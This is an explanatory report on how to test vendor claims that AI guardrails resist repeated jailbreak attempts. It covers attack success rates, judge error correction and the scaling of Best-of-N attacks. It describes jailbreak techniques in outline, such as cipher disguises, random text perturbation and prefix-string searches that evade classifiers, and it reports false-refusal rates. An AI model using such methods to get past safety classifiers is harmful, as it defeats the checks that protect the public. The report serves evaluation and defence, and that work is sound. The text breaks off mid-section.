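# Verifying vendor claims that AI guardrails resist persistent manipulation

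## What a resistance claim says and who can check it

Guardrails are the measures that stop an AI product from giving harmful help, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The companies that sell the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, regularly claim that their guardrails resist repeated attempts to bypass them. These claims appear in launch posts and in system cards, the technical documents that companies publish alongside a new model. Usually the company making the claim also designed the test, chose the attackers and decided what counted as a successful attack. Readers need to know those choices to judge what the reported result means.

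### From the bare model to the product

Companies build guardrails in layers. Developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen requests or answers and block those they rate as harmful. The company also monitors conversations afterward and can ban accounts that look dangerous.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes in some detail how these layers fit together in one product. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model checks the answer and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. For riskier uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it writes. If these classifiers detect a suspicious pattern, the text on the user's screen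 pauses until a second check clears it. Accounts that trigger the monitors too often go through automated and sometimes human review, after which OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban them.

Testing the bare model, with its refusal training but none of the outer layers, is therefore different from testing the product. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. In OpenAI's own measurements, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that an attacker could use a software flaw). With Daybreak Blue, an access tier for vetted defenders, it completed 92%, so a test result for Astra is ambiguous unless it names the tier.

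A score for the model alone usually understates how well the product resists, because an attacker who gets past the refusals must still get past the classifiers. The gap is hard to estimate because it depends on how often both layers fail on the same attack. Suppose a model answers 8.5% of harmful prompts and a classifier misses one harmful answer in ten. If the two fail independently, less than 1% gets through. If the attacks that get past the model also get past the classifier, as much as 8.5% could get through. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make the layers less likely to fail together, but only a test of the whole product can show whether that worked.

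*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 analysis from the nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that companies should report both what a model can do without safety measures and how well those measures hold under attack. A model that knows little chemistry can look safe without a working guardrail, but a successor that knows more would no longer be safe. In FAR.AI's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

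### Jailbreaks and persistence

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its guardrails should prevent. Some jailbreaks work once, on one question, while a universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the red-teaming work of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), Davies compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a user can follow, over many exchanges with the model, to keep getting accurate harmful information.

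Persistent manipulation is a determined person's effort to find such a recipe, or to succeed without one. The person may repeat the same request, since a model's answers vary, or reword it. They may also open with innocent questions and escalate over the conversation. OpenAI also plans for people who split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions or accounts. In biology, the company worries more about repeated, tailored troubleshooting than about a single bad answer, because it expects a would-be attacker to need help at many steps.

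No company can honestly promise that its model has no jailbreaks. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any deep learning model, and aims to make them hard to find. Davies said the institute's team had broken every model it had tested. A guardrail is therefore better judged by how much work it takes to beat, and for which attackers.

### How vendors word their claims

Many resistance claims give the percentage of attacks blocked. Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that on the company's cyber jailbreak tests "Astra refuses 91.5% of requests", against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The corresponding attack success rates (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds, are 8.5% and 41%. OpenAI later explained in the system card that the test covered only the bare model and that the prompts came from attacker programs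 instructed to break earlier models. The older models were therefore bound to do badly. On the high-risk biology prompts in the same set, Sol refused 5.8% and Astra 97.3%, but this does not show that 94% of attacks on Sol succeeded in ordinary use. OpenAI sensibly took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data.

A percentage can also cover far fewer attacks than it seems to. When Anthropic brought back its model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 after a suspension, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked a single jailbreak technique, already known to the company, "in over 99% of cases".

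Other claims are null results, meaning that testers looked for a successful attack and found none. At Fable 5's launch in June, Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak. OpenAI wrote of Astra that "no jailbreaks that met these criteria were identified" by four private red-teaming organizations (a red team attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses). To meet the criteria, a jailbreak had to unlock behavior that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the task well. OpenAI's own automated searches, which used information that no customer gets, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and the company then added mitigations.

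The loosest wording compares a model with the previous one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol". Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described Sol's safeguards as "our most robust yet". According to the security company Penligent, the card also disclosed that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. Both statements about Sol can be true, because a comparison with earlier models doesn't show how robust a model is.

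### What a testable claim must state

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists six things a safety test must specify before anyone can interpret its result: the exact product version, the harms covered, the attacker's access, the number of attempts allowed, what counts as success, and the burden on harmless users. A testable claim about resistance needs the first five, plus the attacker's skill. If one of these is missing, two success rates that look comparable may measure different things.

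The version given in a resistance claim has to identify the guardrails as well as the model. Fable 5 went on sale in June, had a new cyber classifier by the start of July and got a retrained biology classifier in August, but its name stayed the same. A test result from June therefore doesn't describe the product on sale in September. Comparison figures have the same weakness. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that its numbers for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

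It matters which harms a claim covers because companies work harder to prevent some harms than others. Davies described a single model that took the institute's team about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, so getting Fable 5 to write a scam script does not refute a claim about those classifiers.

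The strength of the evidence also depends on the attackers' skill and access. A thousand failed attempts by amateurs are weak evidence about what a professional could do. The private testers of Astra could see which stage of the guardrails had blocked them, which makes the weak stage easier to find, so their failure is stronger evidence of resistance than the same failure by people who saw only a refusal.

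The attempt budget states how many tries, turns, hours and accounts the attackers had, and when they stopped. "More than 1,000 hours" might mean 25 people working a full week each, or a thousand people working one hour each. The usual measure for repeated tries is ASR@N, the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. In its multi-turn tests of Astra, OpenAI scores the same thing from the defender's side, so the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attacks.

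The last element of the claim is the definition of a successful attack. An answer that sounds harmful may be useless in practice, and a polite one may be dangerously accurate, so the vendor should state who or what decided whether an attack succeeded (the judge) and by what rule.

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5.2 offers a sentence to practice on: "Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse". No test result could contradict it. A testable version, with invented figures, might run as follows:

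> Between 1 and 14 November 2026, twenty professional red-teamers attacked Claude Fable 5.2 through its public interface, with the access of an ordinary paying customer and all guardrails on and unchanged throughout. Each worked for 40 hours, with no limit on retries or conversation length and a new account after every ban. They sought help with ten exploit-development tasks from a list fixed beforehand. No one found a single method that worked on more than five of the ten tasks. A method counted as working on a task if two outside security experts, given the model's answer, could run the exploit.

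This claim is narrower than the original. It doesn't cover biology, which would need its own test, or an attacker with 400 hours. But another team could repeat the exercise, and if it found a method that worked on six of the tasks after a day's effort, that would show the first team had missed something within its own budget.

### The cost in false refusals

Any resistance figure should also come with a false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests the system blocks. A vendor can always raise resistance by making the system refuse more, and a system that refuses everything resists every jailbreak but is useless. OpenAI concedes that some of the higher jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, its small, fast model, may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

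The same tradeoff appeared when SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra's safeguarded version. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. Harmless users vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a low false refusal rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If one biology request in 10,000 were harmful and real traffic resembled the test set, which it probably doesn't, then out of a million requests the guardrails would stop 83 harmful ones and about 47,000 harmless ones.

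Anthropic deliberately tunes its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably fine, so that fewer bad ones slip past, and it made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two months after launch, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content. That wording doesn't give a rate, which a buyer would need to judge how much the change reduced resistance.

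### Who can check, and what they can see

Journalists mostly see what other people choose to show them. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported a hacker's claim to have jailbroken the model and the company's reply that it was no real jailbreak. Settling such a dispute requires the full transcript and an agreed definition of a successful jailbreak. Davies said one reason the public signals conflict is that social media posts make jailbreaking look easy and company papers make it look hard, though the two often concern different harms.

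Buyers have access to the real product with every layer on. They are in the best position to measure false refusals, because they can run their own ordinary work through it and count how often it refuses. Attack testing is harder for them, because a blocked request does not show which layer blocked it and a customer who mounts serious attacks may lose the account.

Academics and other outside researchers can add scale and a published method. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Three judge models re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote whether it counted. Both models resisted most attacks, but the remaining gaps were larger than the overall figures suggested.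 The study dates from June, before Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers.

Nonprofit testers depend on the company for access to its models. Before Astra's release, SecureBio examined both the safeguarded model and a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. FAR.AI had no such access for its 2025 comparison, so it had to estimate the models' underlying knowledge from exam questions harmless enough to get past the filters.

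Government institutes can get deeper access. OpenAI has described giving UK AISI helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the monitors that decide what to block. It also switched off individual guardrails for the institute during testing, so that testers could probe one component at a time and learn whether a second layer catches what the first one misses.

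## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Every resistance figure, including Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, is calculated from a judge's verdicts on individual responses. The guardrail looks weaker than it is if the judge counts harmless responses as successful attacks (false positives), and stronger if the judge misses attacks that succeeded (false negatives).

The rule for counting an attack as successful matters as much as the judge's accuracy. Two studies from March 2026 graded responses on a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, counted responses as harmful from level 3, where the model gives some relevant information with heavy caveats. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, set the threshold at level 4, where the content becomes specific and mostly usable. A level 3 response could therefore be a successful attack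 in the first study and a failed one in the second. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* also ignored whether the content was correct, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. That rule suits a study of whether a model is willing to comply, but a buyer can learn little from it about what an attacker would gain.

### Why refusal wording is a poor signal

The cheapest judge to run is a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that". This made more sense when models either complied or declined. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* opens with someone asking ChatGPT for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, information that could be used for a July 4th party or a bomb. In the accompanying paper, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI used to train its models to either comply fully or refuse,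 depending on the user's apparent intent. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to keep the answer itself safe and to be as helpful as the safety policy allows.

A model might respond to a harmful request by explaining the general principle but leaving out the quantities. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would find none and record a successful attack. If a model apologized and then gave the instructions anyway, the same judge would record a failed attack. Avoiding both mistakes requires grading the content of the whole answer.

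### FAR.AI's three-part test

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's comparison of how well leading models resist jailbreaks, graded content with three automated evaluators. Each was the small model GPT-5.4-mini, and each scored the response from 0 to 1 on a different question:

- Compliance: how helpfully does the response fulfill the harmful request? The threshold was 0.75.
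- Relevance: does it address what the attacker actually asked for? The threshold was again 0.75. A model that is asked for a tool to flood a website and supplies a fake login page has done something harmful, but it hasn't served the attacker's goal.
- Rubric coverage: how many of the harmful details on a checklist written for that request does the response contain? Here the threshold was 0.5, because the checklists were deliberately broad and a response can be dangerous without covering everything.

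A response counted as a success only if it met all three thresholds.

To write the checklists, Timm and colleagues gave each request ten times to a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with downloadable weights. They discarded the answers that didn't comply enough, extracted the key information from the rest and sorted it into harmful and harmless topics. Only the harmful topics counted, so an answer that gave only background scored nothing. Because the checklists are based on DeepSeek's answers, a response could score badly for using a correct method that DeepSeek never mentioned, or score well for repeating DeepSeek's mistakes. The team acknowledges that it did not directly assess the answers' accuracy.

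### The check against human labels

Five members of FAR.AI's red team, none of them a specialist in the weapons concerned, labeled 600 responses by hand. They were told not to judge a response solely by whether it opened with a refusal or with "Sure". The automated test agreed with their labels on 89.0% of the responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses they judged not to be jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those they judged to be real ones, so it was much more likely to overstate a guardrail's resistance than to understate it.

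Two people independently labeled a fifth of the sample, and their agreement gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Between the evaluator and the first round of human labels, kappa was about 0.71, so the evaluator agreed with people somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

The published error rates reflect a second review of some of the labels. Reviewers reread the 84 responses on which the automated evaluator and the human had disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 of the labels. This lowered the false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3% and the false-negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Rereading was sensible because human labelers make mistakes, but nobody reread the responses on which the human and the evaluator had agreed, so the review could only improve the evaluator's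 score.

### Correcting a measured rate

A reader who knows a judge's error rates can undo some of the distortion. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. A measured success rate mixes the real successes that the judge caught with the failures that it wrongly flagged:

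> measured rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

> true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

With FAR.AI's error rates, the denominator is 1 − 0.023 − 0.236, or 0.741. A measured success rate of 3% then becomes 0.007 / 0.741, or about 0.9%, and a measured rate of 40% becomes 0.377 / 0.741, or about 51%.

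The correction lowers one figure and raises the other because the balance between wrongly flagged failures and missed successes depends on how often attacks work. When attacks rarely work, nearly all responses are failures, and a few wrongly flagged ones can make up most of the count. Missed successes become the larger error as attacks work more often. For FAR.AI's judge, the two errors cancel out at a success rate of about 9%. If the measured rate is below 2.3%, the formula gives a negative number, which in practice means that the result is indistinguishable from zero with this judge.

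The corrected figures are less precise than they look. FAR.AI's 95% confidence intervals run from 1.1% to 4.4% for the false positive rate and from 18.7% to 29.3% for the false negative rate. If we put the ends of those ranges into the formula, a measured success rate of 3% could mean a true rate between zero and 2.7%, and a measured 40% could mean one between 46% and 56%. Lee and colleagues give a more careful interval that also accounts for the size of the test. In one of their examples, the judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and it takes about 200 human-labeled answers to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points.

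### When the error rates do not transfer

The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new responses as on the labeled ones. FAR.AI's breakdown by type of harm shows how much those rates can vary. The corrected figures below come from applying the formula to the error rates for each type of harm.

| Domain | False positives | False negatives | Measured 3% becomes | Measured 40% becomes |
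|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0% | 33.3% | 4.5% | 60% |
| Chemical | 7.6% | 19.0% | 0% | 44% |
| Cyber | 0% | 11.4% | 3.4% | 45% |
| Explosives | 1.2% | 26.9% | 2.5% | 54% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% | 22.9% | 1.1% | 50% |

Some of these rates are based on very few cases (only 20 of the biology responses were not jailbreaks), so the table is more useful for illustrating the problem than for solving it.

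FAR.AI's sampling method also affects the rates. Of the 600 responses, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This part of the sample was stratified, with quotas that split it about evenly between responses the evaluator had flagged and those it had not. An even split helps find both kinds of error, but real test runs don't split evenly. Among these 400, people found jailbreaks in 58 of the 206 responses that the evaluator had passed as safe. Suppose that in a full run the evaluator flagged only 20% of responses and had the same error rate within each group as in this sample. It would then miss about 54% of real jailbreaks, more than double the published rate.

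The other 200 responses came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely gave in. In the first round, people labeled five of GPT-5.5's responses as jailbreaks, all of which the evaluator had missed, but the second reading reversed all five labels. That left no confirmed jailbreaks from either model, so the evaluator's miss rate on them is unknown. Readers need that rate to interpret a vendor's report that no attacks succeeded. To address this, people can read a random sample of the responses that the evaluator passed. If they read 300 and find no jailbreaks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed responses are jailbreaks.

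Correcting two models' results with the same judge error rates can even reverse the comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that graded answers to exam questions and measured each judge's quality as 1 minus the sum of its two error rates. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3. The correction divides by this score, so a score of 0.09 multiplies any mistake in the estimates about elevenfold. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. A company that compares a new model with its predecessor should therefore check the judge separately on each, especially if it has changed how the new model declines requests.

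Missed successes also make a pass mark stricter than it looks. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. With the overall error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75% on average. With the biology miss rate, even a perfect jailbreak would measure 67% on average. FAR.AI found universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be spread quite so evenly in practice. Still, a "none found" result in biology deserves extra caution.

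### How false successes pile up

A test that imitates a persistent attacker makes many attempts, and the judge can misclassify any of the responses. If a system is perfectly safe and the judge has a false-positive rate of 2.3%, the chance that the judge correctly passes 100 responses in a row is 0.977 to the power of 100, or about 10%. The test would therefore report at least one false "success" about 90% of the time. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If they cluster on a few confusing requests, the chance of at least one false success, averaged across requests, will be lower.

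*A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same effect in real attack data. One attack it examined, Best-of-N, generates up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, its success rate went from the highest of any attack to the lowest after a correction for the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. That correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for missed successes, because people labeled only responses that a judge had already flagged.

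A vendor can fix this with fairly little work. If the guardrail is strong, there will be few flagged responses, and people can read them all before counting any as a success. Where that isn't practical, the paper suggests collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

### Whether several judges are better than one

Many studies use a panel of judge models and take the majority verdict. Owiredu-Ashley tested how well the judges on such a panel agree. An attacking model held 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the same three models independently scored every response. Four of the conversations ended in a jailbreak, and all three judges recognized each one. Most of the disagreement was over whether a response was a hard refusal (level 1) or a soft one that acknowledged the topic or offered an alternative (level 2).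 In one case Gemini gave a 2 where the others gave a 1, and both readings were defensible. These disagreements don't change the success rate, since neither score counts as a success.

This is mildly reassuring about clear cases, but it rests on only four jailbreaks. Each model also graded its own responses, and there was too little data to show whether it favored them. More importantly, the study had no human labels, so it could measure how often the judges agreed but not how accurate they were.

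*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. The researchers compared the verdicts of four established judges with human labels for 6,642 responses, which came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On average the judges were right only slightly more than half the time, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on responses that the other three had all misjudged. Taking a majority vote can't correct a mistake that all the judges share, although it can correct one judge's random error.

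The coin-flip comparison probably overstates the problem for ordinary testing. Another automated judge had already flagged every response in the sample, so it lacked easy cases such as plain refusals. The paper's counts of harmful and harmless responses also contradict the percentages beside them, so the overall share of false alarms is unclear. FAR.AI's 89% came from a newer judge and a sample with many easier cases, so the two accuracy figures aren't comparable.

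### Whether a jailbroken answer is any use

Even a correct verdict that the model complied leaves open whether its answer was any good. It is hard to check directly, because grading bomb instructions takes rare expertise. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around this. They took harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them, either through instructions or through extra training. Then they jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

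> jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures only how good the answers are once the model gives them.

The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of grade-school math problems right. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, its accuracy fell by 91%, which would leave it right about one time in twelve. Other attacks, such as filling the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant, reduced accuracy by almost nothing. How often an attack got past the refusals was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy. Some attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku drew answers more than 99% of the time, so a test that counts only compliance would have rated them as nearly perfect, yet accuracy dropped by as much as 26%.

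Vendors would benefit if jailbreaks generally made models less capable. Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy stayed about as high on a larger Llama model, which suggested that it might persist as models improved. But a year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss was smaller in more capable models. The team, from Anthropic, ran 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions, using Claude models of increasing ability. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7%.

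Much of the difference between the models came from their ability to decode requests. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in a cipher, and the stronger models could read ciphers that Haiku could not. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of phrasing each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The attacks with the highest tax in the earlier one used a second model to rewrite the prompt, and the Anthropic team included only jailbreaks that need no such model. Nobody has shown that the tax from rewriting attacks has become small on the newest models. The tax also depends on the type of task. Across all the Claude models, accuracy fell by 12.0% on the questions that needed the least reasoning and by 21.8% on those that needed the most. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the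 model has to carry out work over many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals still lost 40%. Timm and colleagues cite the Anthropic study as showing that the tax disappears as models improve, which slightly overstates these results.

The average also matters less to a defender than the best attack. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. One that still does is Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It automatically searches for a string of text that gets a request past the classifier when placed before it. It evaded the classifier on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on the harmless questions by only 2%. Searching for strings that evaded the classifier more thoroughly didn't make the answers worse.

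All of this evidence comes from one company's models and from multiple-choice questions about harmless biology, so the loss of ability on a real weapons project could be larger or smaller. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop assuming such a loss when they argue that a model is safe to release. A vendor that wants to rely on the jailbreak tax would have to measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. The severity of a bypass also depends partly on how much the answer adds to what the attacker could already do.

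## How success grows with repeated attempts

Once a judge has a rule for deciding whether one response is a successful attack, a tester can measure what persistence adds. The simplest case is an attacker who makes independent tries at a single harmful request, each with the same probability p of success. All N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

> chance of success within N tries = 1 − (1 − p)^N

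If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding within 10 tries, about 10% within 100 and 63% within 1,000. A per-try success rate therefore means little unless the reader also knows how many tries an attacker can make.

### Why the average rate per try misleads

A vendor that tests many requests often reports only the average success rate on a single try (ASR@1). That isn't enough to work out ASR@N, because guardrails block some requests more reliably than others. The three invented systems below all have the same ASR@1.

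| How difficulty is spread | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | With unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has p = 1% | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Half the requests have p = 2%, the rest never work | 1% | 43% | 50% |
| One request in 100 always works, the rest never work | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Putting the average into the formula gives the top row, the worst case for the defender. If the tries are independent, any variation in difficulty lowers ASR@N below that row. At the other extreme, ASR@N stays at the average no matter how many times the attacker tries. If we treat Astra's 8.5% on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests as an average per try, its ASR@50 could be anywhere from 8.5% to 99%.

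Testers can find out where a system falls in that range by trying each request many times and counting the successes. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated-sampling attacks, gives the exact calculation. If k of M tries at a request succeeded, then the chance that a random N of those tries include at least one success is:

> 1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N things from M. With 5 successes in 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 41%. Averaging this figure over all the requests gives ASR@100. The calculation only works up to the number of tries the tester made, so researchers have looked for ways to forecast success rates beyond that number.

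### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) reports the best-known experiment on repeated attempts. The experiment used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A program made small random changes to the text of a request, such as its capitalization, and sent it to the model being tested. Another model graded the answer. The program repeated this until an answer was flagged as harmful or it had made 10,000 attempts. The researchers then read every flagged answer and counted it as a success if it contained relevant information, even if incomplete.

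A single unaltered attempt worked for 0.6% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 10,000 altered attempts at each request, the success rates rose to 78% and 50%, and GPT-4o reached 89%. Much of the gain came early, with Sonnet already at 41% after 100 attempts. A run of 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. These models are long out of date, and Gemini's optional safety filter was switched off, so the figures can't be applied to current products with all their guardrails on.

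On the strongest text models, 500 randomly altered attempts got harmful answers to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as 500 unaltered ones. But the successful texts were rarely reliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time on average, and 24% on GPT-4o. A vendor who replays a reported jailbreak once and gets a refusal therefore hasn't refuted the report.

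Reading the flagged answers also mattered, because a judge's false alarms accumulate over many tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter judge and about 42% in an informal manual review. But manual review can undercount successes. In the Best-of-N experiment, a false alarm ended the search, so when review rejected it, the request was recorded as unbroken even though later tries might have broken it. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened out.

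For most models, the results fitted a power law:

> −log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

The left side is zero when every request has been broken and larger when fewer have been. The constant a sets the starting level, and b sets how fast the left side falls as tries increase. For Sonnet, −log(ASR) was 0.89 after 100 tries and 0.25 after 10,000. A line through those two points gives a b of about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in tries cuts −log(ASR) nearly in half. If the line continued, 100,000 tries would break 88% of the requests.

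Hughes and colleagues tested this kind of forecast by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 tries and predicting the result after 10,000. On text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final attack success rates, so a vendor using the method would tend to overstate how well its weakest models resist attack.

### Where the power law comes from

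For a single request, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. This shrinks exponentially rather than as a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attributed the power law to differences in difficulty across requests.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose half of all requests have a 10% chance of success per try, a quarter have a 1% chance, an eighth have a 0.1% chance, and so on, with each group half as large and ten times as hard as the one before. Averaging the formula over the groups gives:

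| Tries per request | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests broken | 35% | 67% | 84% | 92% |
| Requests unbroken | 65% | 33% | 16% | 8% |

The share of requests that remain unbroken follows a power law, halving with each tenfold increase in tries. After N tries, the attacker has broken nearly all the requests whose chance of success per try is well above 1 in N, and almost none of those whose chance is well below it. The unbroken share therefore depends on how many requests are very hard to break, even though each request's chance of surviving falls exponentially with the number of tries.

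Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of requests with success probability p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only then. In the Best-of-N data, they found that individual requests followed exponential curves and that most models had the necessary tail of very hard requests. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which had no such tail because the attack broke every request within the budget. On that model, the attack's success rate rose faster than a power law.

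Two studies from 2026 disagree about what happens when N gets very large. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the share of unbroken requests can shrink in two ways:

> unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and success grows polynomially, as in the power law. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of failing on each try, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates. With a minimum chance of 1%, fewer than one request in 20,000 would go 1,000 tries without a failure. In the experiments, adding specially optimized text to the prompt pushed the small model Llama 3.2 3B toward exponential growth, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to polynomial growth under attack.

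Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that this switch to exponential growth may come from the size of the test set. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once the attacker has succeeded on nearly all the others, the curve depends on that request alone, and the curve for a single request is always exponential. Biroli ran up to 10,000 tries on each of 400 requests and repeated the analysis on random subsets. The switch came later in the larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

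Biroli also found that the exponent wasn't fixed before the switch. On the 3-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, it rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after a few hundred, so a straight line through the early data would have underestimated the later success rate. All five models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which a customer of a closed model can't do. The same pattern appeared when characters in the text were changed, but nobody has tested it on a frontier product.

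### Forecasting from a small test

Measuring ASR@10,000 directly on 159 requests can take up to 1.59 million tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, proposed a cheaper method called SABER. It assumes that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, this leads to:

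> ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The formula is again a power law, and α sets its speed. A small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero, so extra tries gain little. (One passage in the paper has this backwards, but the formula leaves no doubt.)

The tester makes n tries at every request, finds the α and β that best fit the counts of successes, and then extends the curve from the measured ASR@n:

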